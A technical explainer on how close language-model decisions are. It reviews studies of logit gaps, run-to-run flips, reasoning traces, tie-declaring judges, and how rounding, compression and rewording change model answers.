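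Lowering the temperature usually reduces flips but doesn't eliminate them. Yagubyan had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compare pairs of good answers to 29 tasks. In 50 runs at temperature 1, the average minority share was 13.3% for GPT-4o-mini and 13.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. In 10 runs at temperature 0, the shares were 2.8% and 7.9%, respectively. Yagubyan attributes the remaining flips to the service, but the experiment shuffled the order of the two answers between runs, so some may be due to the change in order. The drop is also slightly exaggerated, because 10 runs understate the minority share more than 50 do.

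Setting the temperature to zero may not reduce the variation between runs for methods that take a model through many reasoning steps. In *ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025), the spread of scores over repeated runs was about as wide at temperature zero as at 0.7 for the methods tested.

Ayyagari's study is much larger than Yagubyan's and kept the order of the answers fixed. It used four models as judges to compare answers written by other models. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 user questions, each judge compared the answers of ten models with a fixed reference answer, and repeated each of these 5,000 comparisons ten times at temperature zero. AlpacaEval 2 is a similar test with 805 questions.

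| Judge | Pairs of runs that disagree, Arena-Hard | The same, only comparisons with a flip | Pairs of runs that disagree, AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 39.6% | 5.29% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 34.0% | 0.24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 37.8% | 9.71% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | 39.8% | not completed |

Gemini, the main judge, gave the same verdict all ten times in 87.5% of the Arena-Hard comparisons. In the other 12.5%, any given pair of runs disagreed about 40% of the time. Across all comparisons, pairs disagreed 4.9% of the time, which means that between 2.5% and 4.4% of verdicts went against the majority for their comparison, depending on how evenly the verdicts split.

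The 40% figure is high largely because of how Ayyagari selected these comparisons. A comparison is included only if it has at least one flip, and if just one run out of ten differs from the others, 20% of the pairs already disagree. If every split from 1–9 to 9–1 were equally common, the average would be 40.7%. The figure does reflect broad splits, though. Only 26% of Gemini's unstable comparisons had just one run that differed, and half were split 3–7 or more evenly.

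These flips mostly cancelled out in the totals. Repeat runs with the same judge never changed whether a model beat the reference answer overall, but they could change the ranking of two models with close win rates. On AlpacaEval 2, with Gemini as the judge, Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 3.3 70B had win rates of 39.6% and 39.3%, and their order reversed in four of the ten runs.

Some newer systems return a probability for each option without writing any text. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) calls them decision models and tests 14 of them as judges. When Subramanian repeated 50 requests to five of them, each gave the same choice in 96–100% of cases. Even a model that repeated all 50 choices could have a disagreement rate of up to 6%. Since these models already return the probabilities, repeated calls are more useful for checking the service than for measuring the margin.

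### Why a low flip rate does not mean large margins

Haiku's flip rate was about 40 times lower than Sonnet 4.5's. A flip rate depends on the margin relative to the noise, and the noise can differ between models, so the lower rate doesn't show that Haiku had far larger margins on the same comparisons. Suppose two models both have a logit gap of 0.5. If normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1 is added to the gap, the answer flips in 31% of runs. With a standard deviation of 0.1, it flips in fewer than one run in a million.

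Ayyagari's results have several other possible explanations. The experiment did not prevent the cloud platform from reusing stored replies, and a reused reply cannot flip. If the platform reused more replies for Haiku than for the other judges, that alone would lower Haiku's flip rate. Gemini ran with the smallest reasoning budget the platform allowed, and a larger one could have raised or lowered its flip rate. All four judges ran on the same platform, so the results cannot separate the effect of the model from the effect of how the platform serves it.

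The judges also wrote an explanation before each verdict, and each extra token gives two runs another chance to diverge. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), which measured how token probabilities vary between runs on different hardware, concludes that models with shorter answers are less affected. Models whose probabilities lie close to 0 or 1 are also less affected. GPT-4.1, which answered "heads" in all ten coin flips, is an extreme case.

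The chance of seeing a flip also depends on the number of runs. A decision with a true minority rate of 2% shows at least one flip in 18% of ten-run tests and 64% of fifty-run tests. Two studies that report how many items "ever flipped" are comparable only if they used the same number of runs.

As with logit gaps, a tester can still rank one model's decisions by how close they are if the noise is about equally large for all items.

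### Unanimous and wrong

A model can repeat a wrong answer as consistently as a right one. In *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases*, Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B each of 300 questions three times at temperature 0.7. The questions came from MuSiQue, a test that requires combining facts from several passages. All three answers agreed on 127 questions, and on 61 of those (48%) the shared answer was wrong. Agreement was still a sign of accuracy, since the answer chosen by vote was right on 52% of the unanimous questions and only 16% of those with three different answers.

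The researchers also had two copies of the model debate each question. The debate reached the right answer on 47 questions that the vote had got wrong. The vote had been unanimous on 17 of these (36%), so a rule that starts a debate only when the answers differ would have missed them. The paper's abstract gives this share as 66%, but that figure also includes 14 questions on which the vote was split two to one. Debating every question with a unanimous vote would not have helped overall, because the debate also overturned 18 correct unanimous answers.

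With only three runs, some of those unanimous votes were probably close calls that happened to agree. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) used a stricter test, calling an error self-consistent if a model gave the same wrong answer at temperature zero and in all 15 samples at temperature 0.5. On science and trivia questions, larger Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. As a model family improves, repeated runs may therefore fail to expose a growing share of its remaining errors.

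Tan and colleagues then tested a standard error detector that measures how much the meaning of the answers varies between samples. They scored it by how often it rated a wrong answer as more suspicious than a right one, so guessing would score 0.5. Across four models and two sets of questions, it scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on inconsistent errors, but only between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent errors. The low scores are almost inevitable, because such a detector can't distinguish a wrong answer that never varies from a right answer that never varies.

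A second model can reveal some of these errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error. But disagreement between two consistent models does not show which is right. In Ayyagari's study, Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked its own Arena-Hard answers above those of Qwen3-235B in all ten runs, while each of the three Claude judges ranked Qwen3's answers higher in all ten.

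## Models that reason before they answer

Many models now write out their reasoning, called a trace, before they answer. The logits at the answer token then depend on the trace as well as the question. After a trace that ends "so the first applicant is stronger", the model almost always outputs the letter for the first applicant. The logit gap mostly measures how clearly this one trace reached its conclusion, and is weak evidence of how often another trace would have reached the opposite one.

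### One trace and all traces

Write x for the prompt, r for a trace and a for an answer. The probability that the model gives answer a is

P(a|x) = Σ P(r|x) P(a|r,x),

where the sum runs over every trace the model could write. Each term is the chance of writing that trace times the chance of giving answer a after it. The opening words of GPT-4o's replies in Sun and Zhang's nappy experiment worked in the same way, but a trace is far longer and has much more influence on the answer. A logit reading gives P(a|r,x) for a single trace. There are too many possible traces to calculate the sum exactly, so a tester has to estimate it from a sample.

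Suppose a model compares the same two applicants ten times, and six traces end in A and four in B. The decision is close, because the minority share is 40%. But if the chosen letter has a probability of 0.999 each time, the gap in each trace is ln(0.999/0.001) = 6.9, which looks like a clear decision. Averaging over the traces corrects this. The average probability of A is 0.6 × 0.999 + 0.4 × 0.001 = 0.5998, so the log-odds over all ten traces are ln(0.5998/0.4002) = 0.4.

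Averaging the ten gaps instead of the ten probabilities gives a different result: the mean gap is 1.4, which would put A at 80%. Averaging gaps made sense for removing a position effect, but the random choice of trace is part of how the model decides, so the tester wants to keep that randomness in the result.

Reading the final probabilities also no longer reduces the number of runs needed. In the nappy experiment, one reading gave about as much information as 24 sampled answers. When a model reasons first, readings such as 0.999 and 0.001 vary from trace to trace almost as much as the answers themselves, so ten readings give about as much information as ten answers. If six of ten runs answer A, the 95% interval for the true probability of A is 26% to 88%.

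Real traces can be more extreme than this example. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) repeatedly sampled small Qwen and Llama models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions. Even the traces that went against the majority had a median margin of 20.5 at the answer token, or odds of about 800 million to one, as cited by Althoubi (2026) in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* also tested this margin as a way to decide which questions would benefit from a vote, but the method failed.

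### Vision-language models

The most detailed experiments use vision-language models, which answer questions about images. *The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, 2026) tested four instruction-tuned models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, from the Gemma 3, InternVL3 and Qwen3-VL families. Each model answered with and without a request to think step by step. The paper also tested Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a version trained to reason. The four question sets covered pet breeds, general knowledge about photos (OK-VQA), exam subjects (MMMU-Pro-Vision) and maths with figures (MathVista).

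The researchers scored each measure of uncertainty by how well it ranked right answers above wrong ones. A score of 1 means a perfect ranking and 0 means no better than chance. For the Qwen3-VL-8B models, the table compares the probability of the answer with agreement, which is the share of ten sampled answers that match the most common one.

| Questions | Answer probability: no reasoning | Prompted to reason | Trained to reason | Agreement: no reasoning | Prompted to reason | Trained to reason |
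|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pet breeds | 0.71 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.53 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| OK-VQA | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| MMMU-Pro-Vision | 0.45 | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.11 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| MathVista | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.68 | 0.77 |

On MathVista, the Thinking model, which was trained to reason, was right 80% of the time, against 64% for the model that answered directly, but its answer probability was almost no help in telling right answers from wrong ones. Agreement among sampled answers became more informative with reasoning on three of the four sets. The exception was pet breeds, where reasoning did not improve accuracy either. Agreement does well because it compares answers across reasoning traces. Averaging the log-probabilities of the answers instead, using the same kind of ten-answer sample from the Thinking model on MathVista, gave a score of only 0.04.

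The instruction-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B answered 200 MathVista questions over several rounds, reasoning further before each new answer, with all its earlier traces and answers kept in the prompt. The log-probability of its answer was clearly below zero in the first round and close to zero, meaning a probability close to 1, from the second round on. According to Welch and colleagues, the model was becoming more likely to repeat itself without becoming more accurate.

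A masking experiment showed a similar effect within single traces. On 3,900 OK-VQA questions whose trace mentioned the final answer, masking every mention and recalculating the probability of the same answer raised the ranking score from 0.14 to 0.48, close to the 0.50 without reasoning. Masking an equal number of random tokens raised it only to 0.21. On MathVista, masking the answer raised the score less, from 0.12 to 0.20, perhaps because the rest of the working still points to the answer.

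The collapse does not happen in every model. Singal (2026), in *When Thinking Hurts*, asked four models 1,000 yes/no questions about whether an object appears in a photo, at temperature zero. The detection score measures how well answer entropy separates wrong "yes" answers from right ones, with 0.5 equal to guessing. Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, which does not reason, scored 0.90, and the Thinking version scored 0.49. But GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking scored 0.72. InternVL3-8B wrote a reasoning trace for only half the questions. It scored 0.68 on all questions and 0.60 on those with a trace.

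These scores depend on few errors, only 34 wrong "yes" answers for Qwen's Thinking model. The two Qwen versions also differ in their training, so the trace may not explain the whole drop. Welch and colleagues' comparison of prompts avoids this second problem because the model's weights stay the same.

Both studies test whether uncertainty predicts errors rather than measuring how close a decision is. Reasoning tended to raise the answer probability in Welch and colleagues' models whether the answer was right or wrong, and this finding bears more directly on closeness.

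### Text-only models

There is good evidence that reasoning also raises the probability of the chosen answer in text-only models. In *Multiple Choice Questions*, Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025) tested seven models, from Mistral 7B to GPT-4o, on the MMLU exam questions with and without step-by-step reasoning. With reasoning, the average probability of the chosen option rose in all seven models, and it rose more for wrong answers than for right ones.

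Better answers do not explain the rise, because the average mismatch between a model's probabilities and its accuracy grew in every model even on questions where it chose the same option both ways. The mismatch went from 6 to 21 percentage points in Llama 3.1 8B, but only from 7 to 9 in GPT-4o. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same problem from a planned analysis of token probabilities. If a reasoning trace already names option C, it biases the probability of C at the end.

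It is less clear how often the answer probability stops being useful for predicting errors. Althoubi switched reasoning on and off in Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B without changing the weights, and fitted a formula that predicts correctness from six signals. In the 8B model, a higher answer probability raised the predicted chance of a right answer with reasoning off and lowered it with reasoning on. In the 32B model, it lowered that chance in both cases, but more strongly with reasoning on. The entropy of eight sampled answers predicted errors well in all eight models Althoubi tested, with detection scores of 0.83 to 0.88.

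The text-only evidence therefore supports the main point that a high probability after one trace doesn't show a large margin. Because GPT-4o changed only slightly, it is still unclear how large the effect is in the leading models of late 2026.

A model's stated confidence may behave differently. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that in 33 of 36 settings, stated confidence matched accuracy better in reasoning models than in comparable models without reasoning. But a model can still state high confidence in one answer on one run and in the opposite answer on another.

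### Sampling whole traces

The direct remedy is to run the model several times, reasoning included, and count the answers. This estimates P(a|x) even when a service hides the reasoning trace. The estimate applies only to the temperature used. Temperature affects every token of the trace, so the simple formula for converting a gap between temperatures no longer holds.

The drawback is that generating the traces takes a lot of compute. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking wrote an average of 1,373 reasoning tokens per MathVista question, for an answer of one or two tokens. Ten traces for each of 500 questions would take almost 7 million tokens. The runs are independent, so a tester can run them in parallel.

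Reasoning can also make a model's errors more uniform. Althoubi calculated the chance that two wrong answers to the same question match. On GPQA-Diamond, turning reasoning on raised this chance from 65% to 77% in Qwen3-8B, and the chance rose in all ten combinations of model and question set. Matching errors are less of a problem for measuring margins than for catching mistakes, because a model that keeps reaching the same wrong answer really is unlikely to change it on the next run.

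### Forcing an answer early

Making the model answer before it reasons and reading the logits there takes much less compute, because it needs only one short run. These readings can be quite good for models that grade text. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) averaged the possible ratings, weighted by their token probabilities. In 30 of 40 comparisons, judges that did not reason were more accurate than judges that did.

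A margin measured before the model reasons applies to the answer it would give without reasoning, which may not be its final answer. Prompted reasoning raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on MathVista from 64% to 70%, so it changed at least 6% of the answers. An early measurement could show a large margin for an answer that the model drops after reasoning.

A tester can also stop a trace partway, add an answer stem and read the options there. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) suggests that these readings rarely change gradually. In gpt-oss-20b's traces on maths problems, confidence in the final answer was mostly near either its level without reasoning or its final level, and in most traces a single sentence accounted for the switch. The switch came after 13–23% of the trace in one Gemma 4 model and after 43–68% in gpt-oss-20b. In *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026), five models wrote 41–52%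 of their reasoning tokens after a trial answer first matched the final one. A reading in the second half of a trace will therefore often be as extreme as one at the end.

Forced readings may be more useful for deciding which questions need more samples. In *Learning When to Sample*, Xiong, Guo and colleagues (2026) calculated the probability of every option after each sentence of one trace. A small neural network combined these probabilities with the entropy and wording of each sentence to predict whether the final answer was right. If the network predicted that the answer was probably wrong, the system sampled more traces.

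Across five models and four sets of multiple-choice questions, this method used 72% fewer tokens than sampling ten traces for every question, and accuracy fell by 0.4 percentage points. It requires access to the model's probabilities, and training the network requires questions with known answers. The data it produces are also incomplete for measuring margins, because a question that the network accepts after one trace has no flip count, even if a second trace would have given another answer.

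### The entropy and length of the trace

Two further signals come from a single ordinary run. Trace entropy is the average entropy of the next-token probabilities over the whole trace, and length is the number of tokens in the trace. Trace entropy requires the full probabilities at each token, but length requires only a token count.

In Singal's test of Qwen's Thinking model, answer entropy had a detection score of 0.49, trace entropy 0.65 and length 0.71. For GLM, trace entropy scored 0.76, slightly better than answer entropy. On a harder set of visual questions with 129 wrong "yes" answers, trace entropy scored 0.76 for Qwen and length scored 0.71.

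Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, tested text-only models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They trained classifiers to predict errors from the level and slope of the uncertainty along each trace. On school maths problems, the best detection score was 0.81, and the first 300 tokens were enough to reach 0.80. On logic puzzles, their simpler classifier scored from 0.52 to 0.80, depending on the model. They also tracked uncertainty about the eventual answer, but this predicted errors slightly less well and required an extra forward and backward pass through the model at every step.

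Length is a weaker guide for single questions. *U-Space* (2026) reports that the median wrong trace was 1.3 to 4.8 times as long as the median right one, depending on the benchmark, but the lengths of the two groups overlapped substantially. In Althoubi's data, length had detection scores of 0.76 to 0.97 on open-ended maths but only 0.52 to 0.80 on multiple-choice questions, and its scores fell on new sets of questions.

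Other signals can simply reflect the length of the reasoning. Counting words such as "maybe" and "wait" scored 0.81 for Qwen3-8B on maths problems, but only 0.47 once Althoubi removed the effect of length. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (2026) raises the same concern about average token confidence. A tester who uses trace entropy should therefore check that it adds information beyond a simple token count.

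Neither entropy nor trace length measures the margin directly. A model may need a long trace to multiply two large numbers, yet reach the same answer every time. It may take only three sentences to choose between two similar applicants and still pick different ones on different runs. Entropy and length are more useful for choosing which items to sample more heavily.

### When a judge can declare a tie

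Sampled verdicts contain more information if the judge may also declare a tie. Dadkhahi, Trabelsi and colleagues (2025), in *Distribution-Calibrated Inference Time Compute for Thinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, sampled several traces and verdicts for each pair of texts. They used only the counts of verdicts, because a judge's rating is nearly certain once it has written a trace. From the counts they calculated two quantities:

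lean = ½ ln((A + 1)/(B + 1)) and tie score = ln((T + 1)/(n + 1)),

where A, B and T are the numbers of verdicts for A, for B and for a tie, and n is the total. Adding 1 avoids taking the logarithm of zero. The table works out four cases with twelve verdicts each.

| A | Tie | B | Lean | Tie score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 | −2.56 |
| 0 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 4 | 0.09 | −1.18 |
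| 9 | 3 | 0 | 1.15 | −1.18 |

A majority vote gives A in both of the last two cases, though the lean is about thirteen times larger in one than in the other. The first two cases both have a lean of zero, and only the tie score distinguishes them.

Dadkhahi and colleagues then turn the lean and the tie score into probabilities for A, B and a tie. These are proportional to eᵘ, e⁻ᵘ and e^η, where u = β × lean and η = η₀ + γ × tie score. They fit β, η₀ and γ on a small set of pairs with known labels, usually 50 to 100. Because they count choosing A when the label is B, or B when it is A, as twice as bad as an error involving a tie, the best rule is to name a winner only if its probability exceeds one half.

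With twelve verdicts per pair from Gemini 2.5 Flash, this method beat majority voting on all eight tasks. On a task about factual accuracy, it matched the correct label 57% of the time, compared with 42% for majority voting. Ties made up 53% of the correct labels on that task, but majority voting produced a tie in only about 6% of cases. Part of the gain probably comes from the labelled pairs, which majority voting does not use. A tester who wants the judge's own margin should report the lean and the share of ties before fitting, because fitting adjusts the verdicts to match outside labels.

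An even split and a run of declared ties are different kinds of closeness. If the model picks each text in six of twelve traces, it finds a winner every time, but the next verdict is as unpredictable as a coin toss and the flip rate is at its highest for a two-way choice. If it judges the texts equal in all twelve traces, the next verdict will very probably be another tie, and the flip rate is zero.

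The two cases can also behave differently if the tester removes the tie option. The split decision will probably stay split, but the declared ties could all go the same way if the judge has even a slight preference, for example for the first position. Dadkhahi and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash 336 pairs of translations that people had rated as ties, each in both orders. When the model had to choose, it picked the first translation 385 times and the second 287 times. With ties allowed, it picked the first 220 times and the second 199 times, and declared 253 ties. Allowing ties therefore removed 165 choices of the first translation and 88 of the second, so most of the ties replaced choices that had favoured the first position.

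The tie rate also depends heavily on the prompt. Gemini judged the same translations under three wordings of the instructions and had tie rates of 12%, 21% and 38%, so tie rates are comparable only between items judged with the same prompt. The tester should also count the verdicts separately for each order of the two texts, because six verdicts for each side may mean either that the traces disagree or that the judge chose whichever text came first all twelve times.

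## How well the logit gap predicts flips under rounding, rewording and reordering

The softmax function lets us calculate how often sampling at temperature 1 reverses a choice with a given logit gap, but not how often the choice would flip if the service rounded its numbers differently, a user made a typo or the two options were swapped. Researchers have tested all three changes, and the gap predicts some of the flips very well and others little better than chance.

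The reported score for most of the tests is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that a randomly chosen decision that flipped had a smaller gap beforehand than a randomly chosen decision that did not, with ties counting as half. For example, if two decisions with gaps of 0.2 and 1.5 flipped and three with gaps of 1, 3 and 5 did not, the flipped decision had the smaller gap in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is about 0.83. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. Because the score depends only on the ranking, it can be high whether 1% or 30% of decisions flip. It also tends to be higher when a test contains many very clear decisions, which are easy to rank as unlikely to flip.

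### A formula for random noise

Let m be the logit gap before the disturbance, positive if A leads and negative if B leads. The disturbance changes the gap to m + ε. Suppose that ε follows a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ, and that it does not depend on m. If A leads, the answer flips when ε is below −m. The chance of this is Φ(−m/σ), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. If B leads, ε has to exceed |m|, which by symmetry has the same chance for a gap of the same size. In both cases,

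P(flip) = Φ(−|m|/σ).

The standard deviation σ is the noise scale of the disturbance. With σ = 0.5, the formula gives these values.

| Logit gap | Gap divided by σ | Chance of a flip |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 31% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 16% |
| 1 | 2 | 2.3% |
| 2 | 4 | 0.003% |

To estimate σ, a tester measures each item's gap before and after the disturbance and takes the standard deviation of the changes. If the gaps of five items change by +0.4, −0.6, +0.1, +0.5 and −0.4, the mean change is 0 and σ is about 0.5. Five items are far too few for a reliable estimate, but with 200 the estimate will usually be within 10% of the true value. Each disturbance has its own σ, so an estimate for rounding errors does not apply to typing errors.

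*MarginGate* (Chu, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) starts from the rule that if a disturbance moves no logit by more than d, it cannot reverse a gap larger than 2d, because at worst the top logit falls by d and the runner-up rises by d. Under normally distributed noise, a flip is possible at any gap, but its probability quickly becomes tiny as the gap grows.

### Rounding

Most models calculate with 16-bit numbers in one of two formats, BF16 and FP16, which round differently. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, ran the small model TinyLlama 1.1B on 100 school maths problems in both formats at temperature zero. Repeating a run in the same format gave identical text, but changing the format changed the text for 59 problems. At the token where the two texts first differed, the median logit gap between the top two tokens was about 0.00001, and the two were exactly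 tied in 30 of the 59 cases. For the problems with identical texts, the median gap at a comparable token was 5.9.

Du and colleagues put the noise in a single logit at about 0.026. If the errors in the two leading logits are independent, the noise in the gap is √2 × 0.026 = 0.037, and a gap of 0.1 flips about 0.3% of the time. So when a model answers with a single letter, rounding is likely to change the answer only if the two logits are almost exactly tied.

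A long answer is much more likely to change, because it contains hundreds of small decisions and one flipped token can change everything after it. Across the six models Du and colleagues tested, 49–100% of prompts produced different texts in the two formats. With Qwen2.5 3B, 19% of the maths answers changed between right and wrong.

The gap at the final label is therefore a poor predictor of whether rounding will change a reasoned answer. *Exact on Paper* (2026) instead used the 10th percentile of gaps from the whole output. This predicted with an AUROC of 0.89 which answers flipped when a service restarted, reordered its requests or switched on speed-ups that should in theory change nothing. But output length predicted flips almost as well, with an AUROC of 0.88 for the speed-ups.

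A narrow gap between the top two tokens cannot explain every rounding flip. Chu and colleagues compared runs of the same prompt alone and in a batch with other requests. Batching changed 0.3–1.3% of tokens in five models. In four of the models, the two competing tokens were always among the top three. In the fifth, a small model distilled from DeepSeek R1, about a tenth of the flips involved a token from outside the top 50.

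Rounding also limits how finely a tester can measure the gap. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, notes that BF16 logits can only take values 0.0625 to 0.25 apart, so the top two tokens were exactly tied at about 1% of steps in a typical test. The real difference may be 0.1 even when the measured gap is zero. For the analyses of margins, Felicio calculated the model's last layer in 32 bits, which gives a finer measurement.

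### Compression

Compression makes a model smaller and faster, usually by storing its weights in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16. This disturbs the logits far more than switching between 16-bit formats does. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) compressed Llama 2 and Yi chat models with six methods. Average accuracy moved by no more than about 2 percentage points, but up to 13.6% of answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right, which they called flips. They did not count changes from one wrong answer to another, which would have raised the number of flips on the MMLU exam questions by 43%. A tester measuring margins should count those too.

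Gains and losses nearly cancelled, which seems odd because the models had more right answers than wrong ones, and a changed wrong answer becomes right only if it moves to the one right option. Dutta and colleagues attribute this to the smaller margins of wrong answers. On MMLU, Llama 2 70B gave its chosen option an average lead of 0.76 in probability when it was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. Rounding the model with one 4-bit method changed 5% of its right answers and 13% of its wrong ones.

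If compression acts like random noise, it should narrow gaps about as often as it widens them. Felicio checked this at close calls in 372 compressed or otherwise altered copies of open models, and the median share of narrowing changes was 50.4%. For small disturbances, the flip rate is then roughly

(density of gaps near zero) × (average size of the change) / 2,

because only half of the changes point towards a flip. If 5% of decisions have gaps spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the average change is 0.2, about 0.5% of decisions flip. Large gaps do not enter the calculation at all, so two models with the same average gap can have very different flip rates.

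Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026) tested the Gaussian formula in *The Vulnerability Window* using reward models, which give each text a single score. The difference between two texts' scores takes the place of the logit gap. The researchers compressed eight reward models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, to 4 bits and compared their choices with those of the uncompressed versions. On RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs of answers, compression changed between 1.1% and 12.3% of choices. In one Llama model it changed 119 choices, 60 from right to wrong and 59 from wrong to right, so accuracy fell only from 88.41% to 88.38%.

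In all 30 combinations of model and compression method, 89–100% of the flips had a gap of less than 2σ. Ranking the RewardBench pairs by gap gave an AUROC of 0.927. The formula was worse at predicting the number of flips, which it overestimated in all 30 combinations. For the smallest model under one method, the predicted flip rate was 11.8% and the true rate was 7.5%. The researchers had estimated σ on half of the pairs and tested the formula on the other half.

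They could not fully explain the excess. Some methods shrink a model's gaps, which increases σ without reversing any choice, but a formula that allowed for this shrinkage did better in only 17 of the 30 combinations.

The formula instead predicted too few flips in two of six cases where chat models acted as judges. Shewale and colleagues measured the gap between the judges' logits for A and B, averaged over both orders. For Qwen2.5 3B with simple rounding to 4 bits, the predicted flip rate was 23.6% and the actual rate was 37.6%. Flips occurred even at gaps of 3 to 5σ, where the predicted chance is about 0.1% or less. A tester should therefore check the 2σ limit for a judge before treating it as safe.

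Counting flips also predicts the flip rate better than the formula does if the new items resemble the old ones. On RewardBench, the flip rate in a sample of 200 pairs predicted the rate in the rest with an average error of 0.99 percentage points, compared with 2.35 for the formula. The formula did better when one set was used to predict the flip rate in a different one. Between RewardBench and a set of maths problems, its errors were 0.59 and 1.10 points in the two directions, compared with 3.40 in both for counting. The flip rate depends on how many close calls a set contains, and only the formula takes the new set's gaps into account.

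### Gaps in units of noise

Dividing each gap by σ also makes models comparable. After one compression method, the noise scale of the gaps was slightly larger for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 reward model than for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model (1.00 against 0.87). But only 1.2% of the Qwen3 model's choices flipped, compared with 3.8% for Llama, because its gaps were much wider. Within the Qwen3 family, the share of choices with a gap below 2σ fell from 24.9% in the smallest model to 7.0% in the largest.

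The same division helps with models that give extreme probabilities. If one model's logits are three times as large as another's, its gaps and noise are also three times as large. A threshold of 2σ therefore gives the same number of close calls for both models, unlike a fixed threshold.

### When compression does real damage

The gap predicts flips well only while the compressed model still works properly. In *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, Rane (2026) converted four image classifiers to 8-bit versions for phones and servers. Before the main runs, Rane registered a prediction that the original model's margin would identify the flips with an AUROC of at least 0.85 for every main conversion method.

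The prediction held for two of the classifiers, ResNet 50 and DeiT, which lost less than 2 percentage points of accuracy and had scores between 0.90 and 0.97. It failed for MobileNetV3 and EfficientNet, which lost between 2.6 and 84 points and had scores as low as 0.63. One conversion changed 98% of EfficientNet's decisions, and a change that large reverses clear decisions as well as close ones. These classifiers are not language models, but *Exact on Paper* found a milder version of the same pattern in text. Compression to 8 bits also flipped answers with moderate gaps, and the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.78.

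Rane also shows how to use close calls to detect changes to a model. Of the 200 images with the smallest margins for ResNet 50, chosen before any conversion, 51 changed class under one conversion method, compared with 10 of 200 random images. A short list of known close calls can therefore reveal that a provider has altered a model, even if its accuracy hasn't changed.

### Building a rewording test

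A rewording test takes more preparation than a rounding test, because a flip is meaningless if the new wording asks a different question.

1. List what has to stay the same: numbers, negations, words such as "all" and "some", and the options and their order. Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, studied missing apostrophes, missing accents and typing errors in French. They protected numbers and key words, and ruled out known edits that produce a different word, such as turning *d'eux* ("of them") into *deux* ("two").

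2. Write several rewordings of different kinds. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, used synonyms, changes of grammar and irrelevant extra sentences.

3. Compare each rewording with the original without looking at the tested model's answers. An AI reviewer approved 707 of the 746 rewordings that Hu and colleagues collected, and rejected 18 because the meaning had changed. Yu and colleagues had two models screen all 4,200 of their items and three people check a sample, and replaced four items.

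4. Fix the set before running the tested model, so that nobody can drop inconvenient rewordings later.

5. Run the original prompt twice as well. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, subtract the flips that a plain repeat causes from those that a changed prompt causes, and call the difference the excess.

Published rewordings need the same check. Hu and colleagues also used a published set of exam questions, each rewritten in six ways. In an AI-assisted review of 100 questions, two types of rewrite passed for all 100, one passed for 61 and three passed for none. The review was strict and no person confirmed its labels, but it suggests that some published "paraphrase" flips may be reasonable responses to a changed question.

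### What the gap predicts about rewording

Yu and colleagues tested six models on 3,360 French items, from film-like everyday stories to mathematics, with lightly and heavily edited versions of each item. They split the items that a model had first answered correctly into four equal groups by the gap in probability between the top two options. If the gap were irrelevant, each group would contain about 25% of the flips from right to wrong.

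| Model | Answers changed by heavy edits | Right-to-wrong flips in the closest quarter, light edits | The same, heavy edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 5.9% | 92% | 86% |
| Qwen3 14B | 4.9% | 96% | 83% |
| Qwen3 32B | 4.5% | 92% | 94% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 11.5% | 73% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 6.7% | 97% | 85% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5.4% | 94% | 87% |

The quarter of items with the smallest logit gaps contained most of the flips in every model, though this was less clear in the smallest model. Even in that quarter, most answers did not flip. Heavy edits turned 90 of Qwen3 14B's right answers into wrong ones, and 75 of these were among the roughly 660 items in that quarter. That is a flip rate of 11%, compared with less than 1% for the other three quarters together.

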